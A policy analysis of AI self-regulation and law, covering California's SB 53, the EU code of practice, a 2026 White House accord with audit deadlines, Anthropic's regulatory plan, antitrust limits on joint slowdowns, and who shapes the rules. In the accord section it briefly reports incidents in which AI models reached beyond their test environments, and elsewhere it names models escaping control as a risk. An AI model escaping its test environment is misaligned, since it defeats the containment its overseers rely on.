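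California's SB 53, passed in 2025, stays much closer to what companies were already doing than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and could have made them liable for disasters. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. These requirements resemble the frameworks promised in Seoul and the system cards that leading developers already published. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

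SB 53 also added requirements that companies had not adopted themselves. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses the complaint that companies were weakening their commitments without explanation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. But SB 53 does not require a company to keep the central promise from Seoul, which was to stop if its model became too dangerous.

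The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fulfilled that promise. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code or in some other way. Under the chapter for the most powerful models, signatories go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and tell the office about serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

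OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

| State rule | Earlier company practice | How closely it follows | What the state added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and Swiss law on private security | The 2010 code | Very closely | Loss of business or legal penalties |
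| US satellite disposal rule, 2022 | Five-year aim in the 2019 space code | Closely on the number of years | A licence condition that covers more satellites |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Safety frameworks and system cards | Closely, but without the promise to halt | Incident reports, protection for employees, fines |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Safety frameworks and the Seoul promises | Closely, including the promise to halt | Reports to a regulator, backed by the AI Act |

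Existing practice made these rules easier to write, because officials could see that companies were able to follow them. It also limited the rules' scope, because legislators who copy a company's safety framework also copy its choice of risks, which are mostly criminals, terrorists and models that escape control. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so the European code leaves out the uses that most worry a rival's defence ministry.

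### The White House Accord

The US federal government has already followed voluntary promises with a state measure, then revoked it. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, published in July 2023, seven companies agreed that independent experts would do some of their safety testing. When eight more joined, the White House (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, according to the White House (2024), built on the commitments of all 15 companies. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but leading companies kept inviting outsiders to test some of their models.

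In June 2026 Trump signed an order that sought early government access to powerful models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Trump put off signing that draft after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) notes the signed order's continuity with Biden's voluntary commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the weaker order. OpenAI added that safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions", Fortune (2026) reported.

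The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers and requires companies to stop their models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

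The text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What the company will do, and by when | Who outside could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Anyone can read a published roadmap, but only the auditor can test the controls |
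| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | The auditor |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Anyone, if the company names the firm |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Shareholders, if the company tells them |

These are specific dates for identifiable acts, which the 2023 promises lacked. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract for an audit, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing one. The pledges also remain voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

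People who sell audits have been the most specific critics. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by an executive at another audit firm, calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would gain from a market reserved for accredited auditors, but the history of financial auditing supports their criticism. American accountants reviewed one another's work until the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect and discipline auditors. Certification in the chemical industry also gives reason for caution, since researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

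The Accord could prepare the way for a law or forestall one. Its signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and they will meet regularly to write standards that legislators could use. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as a claim that the job was done.

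Another economic model may fit better than the one in which companies make concessions to stop a campaign. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may sponsor voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones. In the American case, though, much of the opposition came from the president, so he was not choosing the Accord as a second-best substitute for a law he wanted.

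The politics could change soon. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for legislation. A month after the election, the companies agreed to dates. The forestalling model predicts this sequence when the threat of regulation rises, though the task force may simply have reached the next item on its agenda.

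### When companies ask for rules

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow automated AI development. Their employers could not do this alone, since a company that slows by itself may only lose its place to a competitor.

Amodei has long relied on example as well as law to spread safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that competitors become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. This may explain how system cards spread, but the method works less well when a practice would cost a company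 more than losing a few recruits.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei conceded that the measures Anthropic had backed until then, such as transparency laws, were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic had supported SB 53, one of those measures, and still asked for more a year later, which is some evidence against the fear that a modest law satisfies everyone.

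In the more ambitious November essay, Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government would be able to block dangerous training. A company that built a model much stronger than its last would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to develop a successor, but Amodei opposes a general pause. He also argued that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, although he had signed an accord two months earlier under which they regulate themselves.

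Anthropic has started following parts of the plan voluntarily and working with embedded evaluators. This makes the plan more credible than a speech would and gives officials a trial to learn from, though Anthropic can end the trial at any time.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulators or rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A waiting period for everyone could preserve its lead, and small developers would find audits and resident evaluators harder to afford.

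Parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic, however. A company with the strongest model has the most to lose from a delay in using it, and a power to block training could be used against Anthropic first. Legislators can also reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers, as California did by applying SB 53's heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Industry influence does not always favour more regulation. Sacks himself was among those who objected before the cut from 90 days to 30.

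The basic forestalling model does not explain why a company would ask for a law stricter than its own practice. One explanation is that Anthropic, like the DNA manufacturers that already screen, wants its competitors to bear the same costs. Amodei may also believe what he writes about the danger. For a legislator, the motive matters less than whether the rule would still be good if a competitor had proposed it.

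Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan has so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's September essay on slowing down.

### What competition law allows

Within a week of that September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to let companies discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

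American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise to release products more slowly could be one. A safety motive is not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members competing on price, although the society argued that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The subscribers still have to prove an agreement, and public praise for the same idea from several executives is not normally enough by itself.

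Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby for a law, even one that would harm their competitors. Competitors who want to slow down therefore face much less legal risk if they ask Congress to require it than if they agree among themselves. In this respect antitrust law pushes companies toward state measures.

Antitrust law also limits what companies can do together in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out what its members could tell one another, and the chemical industry's association hesitated to punish members partly because it feared the same law. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. In November,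 most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance.

A joint pause with Chinese developers, of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed in June, would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Without government backing, the world's main suppliers would be agreeing among themselves to hold back their products.

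### Who gets a say

Karpf's main objection is that the AI industry may not have the legitimacy to police itself at all. Six companies and a president agreed on the Accord. Nobody elected the executives, and the people who would suffer from a failure had no say. The private security association shows that companies can share power with outsiders, and the EU let hundreds of outsiders take part in drafting its code. Both arrangements are less accountable than a legislature but better than a meeting of chief executives.

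Poorer countries have even less influence. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Company codes rarely include firms from these countries either, because few of them develop frontier models. These countries may still import the models, just as Iraqis and Afghans were affected by the conduct of foreign guards, but Iraq and Afghanistan at least helped to write the Montreux Document.

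The usual reply is that inclusive forums have been slow and that waiting for them leaves everyone unprotected, which is true of the working group on space. But official talks are not always inclusive. A veto, for example, kept the Tech Accord out of the UN's discussions on cybersecurity. A small group can do useful work if outsiders may read its rules, object to them and join later. The Forum's private exchanges do not meet these conditions. The frameworks published under SB 53 meet the first one, since outsiders can read them.

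Small groups also multiply, so a developer may have to reconcile its Seoul promises with the European code, Californian law and the Accord, and also meet different expectations in China. Some of this duplication is harmless, because one safety framework can satisfy much of both the Californian and the European rules. It becomes a problem when companies choose the group with the weakest demands, as Meta could by signing the Accord after refusing the European code. For rival states, the worse danger is separate American and Chinese rules that use similar words but have no shared way to check compliance.

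### Can confidence-building measures replace a treaty?

Governments have had a similar argument about their own confidence-building measures. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, ten states that submitted a roadmap toward a treaty in 2022 said that such measures must not replace the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries, took the same position. Pakistan added in 2023 that the measures are meaningful as a complement to binding rules.

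Other governments treated the measures as a goal in themselves or as a starting point. Russia discussed their role in regional and global security without connecting them to a treaty. Türkiye wanted to give them priority and proceed step by step, to create better conditions for the rest of the talks. Britain's delegate argued that the measures are necessary with or without a treaty, because a treaty "cannot adequately fulfil" the need for them and states would still need them to put one into practice. Puscas, who collected these statements, notes that each government's view of the measures matched its general position in the talks.

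Britain is right that states with a treaty still need confidence-building measures such as contact points, notices and exchanges of information. Even if certain weapons were banned, a naval officer would need to know whom to call when a foreign drone behaves strangely. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention added such measures 14 years after agreeing to ban biological weapons. But British officials had also argued against a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and a government that takes this view has no reason to worry if no treaty follows the measures.

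The warning from treaty supporters is also reasonable, because states have filed biological weapons returns for decades without this leading to verification. But that does not show that the returns prevented verification, and the United States gave other reasons when it rejected the 2001 inspection text.

Company rules have been a minor obstacle in the weapons talks. OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their limits on military work during the negotiations, so opponents of a treaty have fewer company promises to cite. Opponents can make a better argument by citing a voluntary declaration between governments, such as the American one on military AI.
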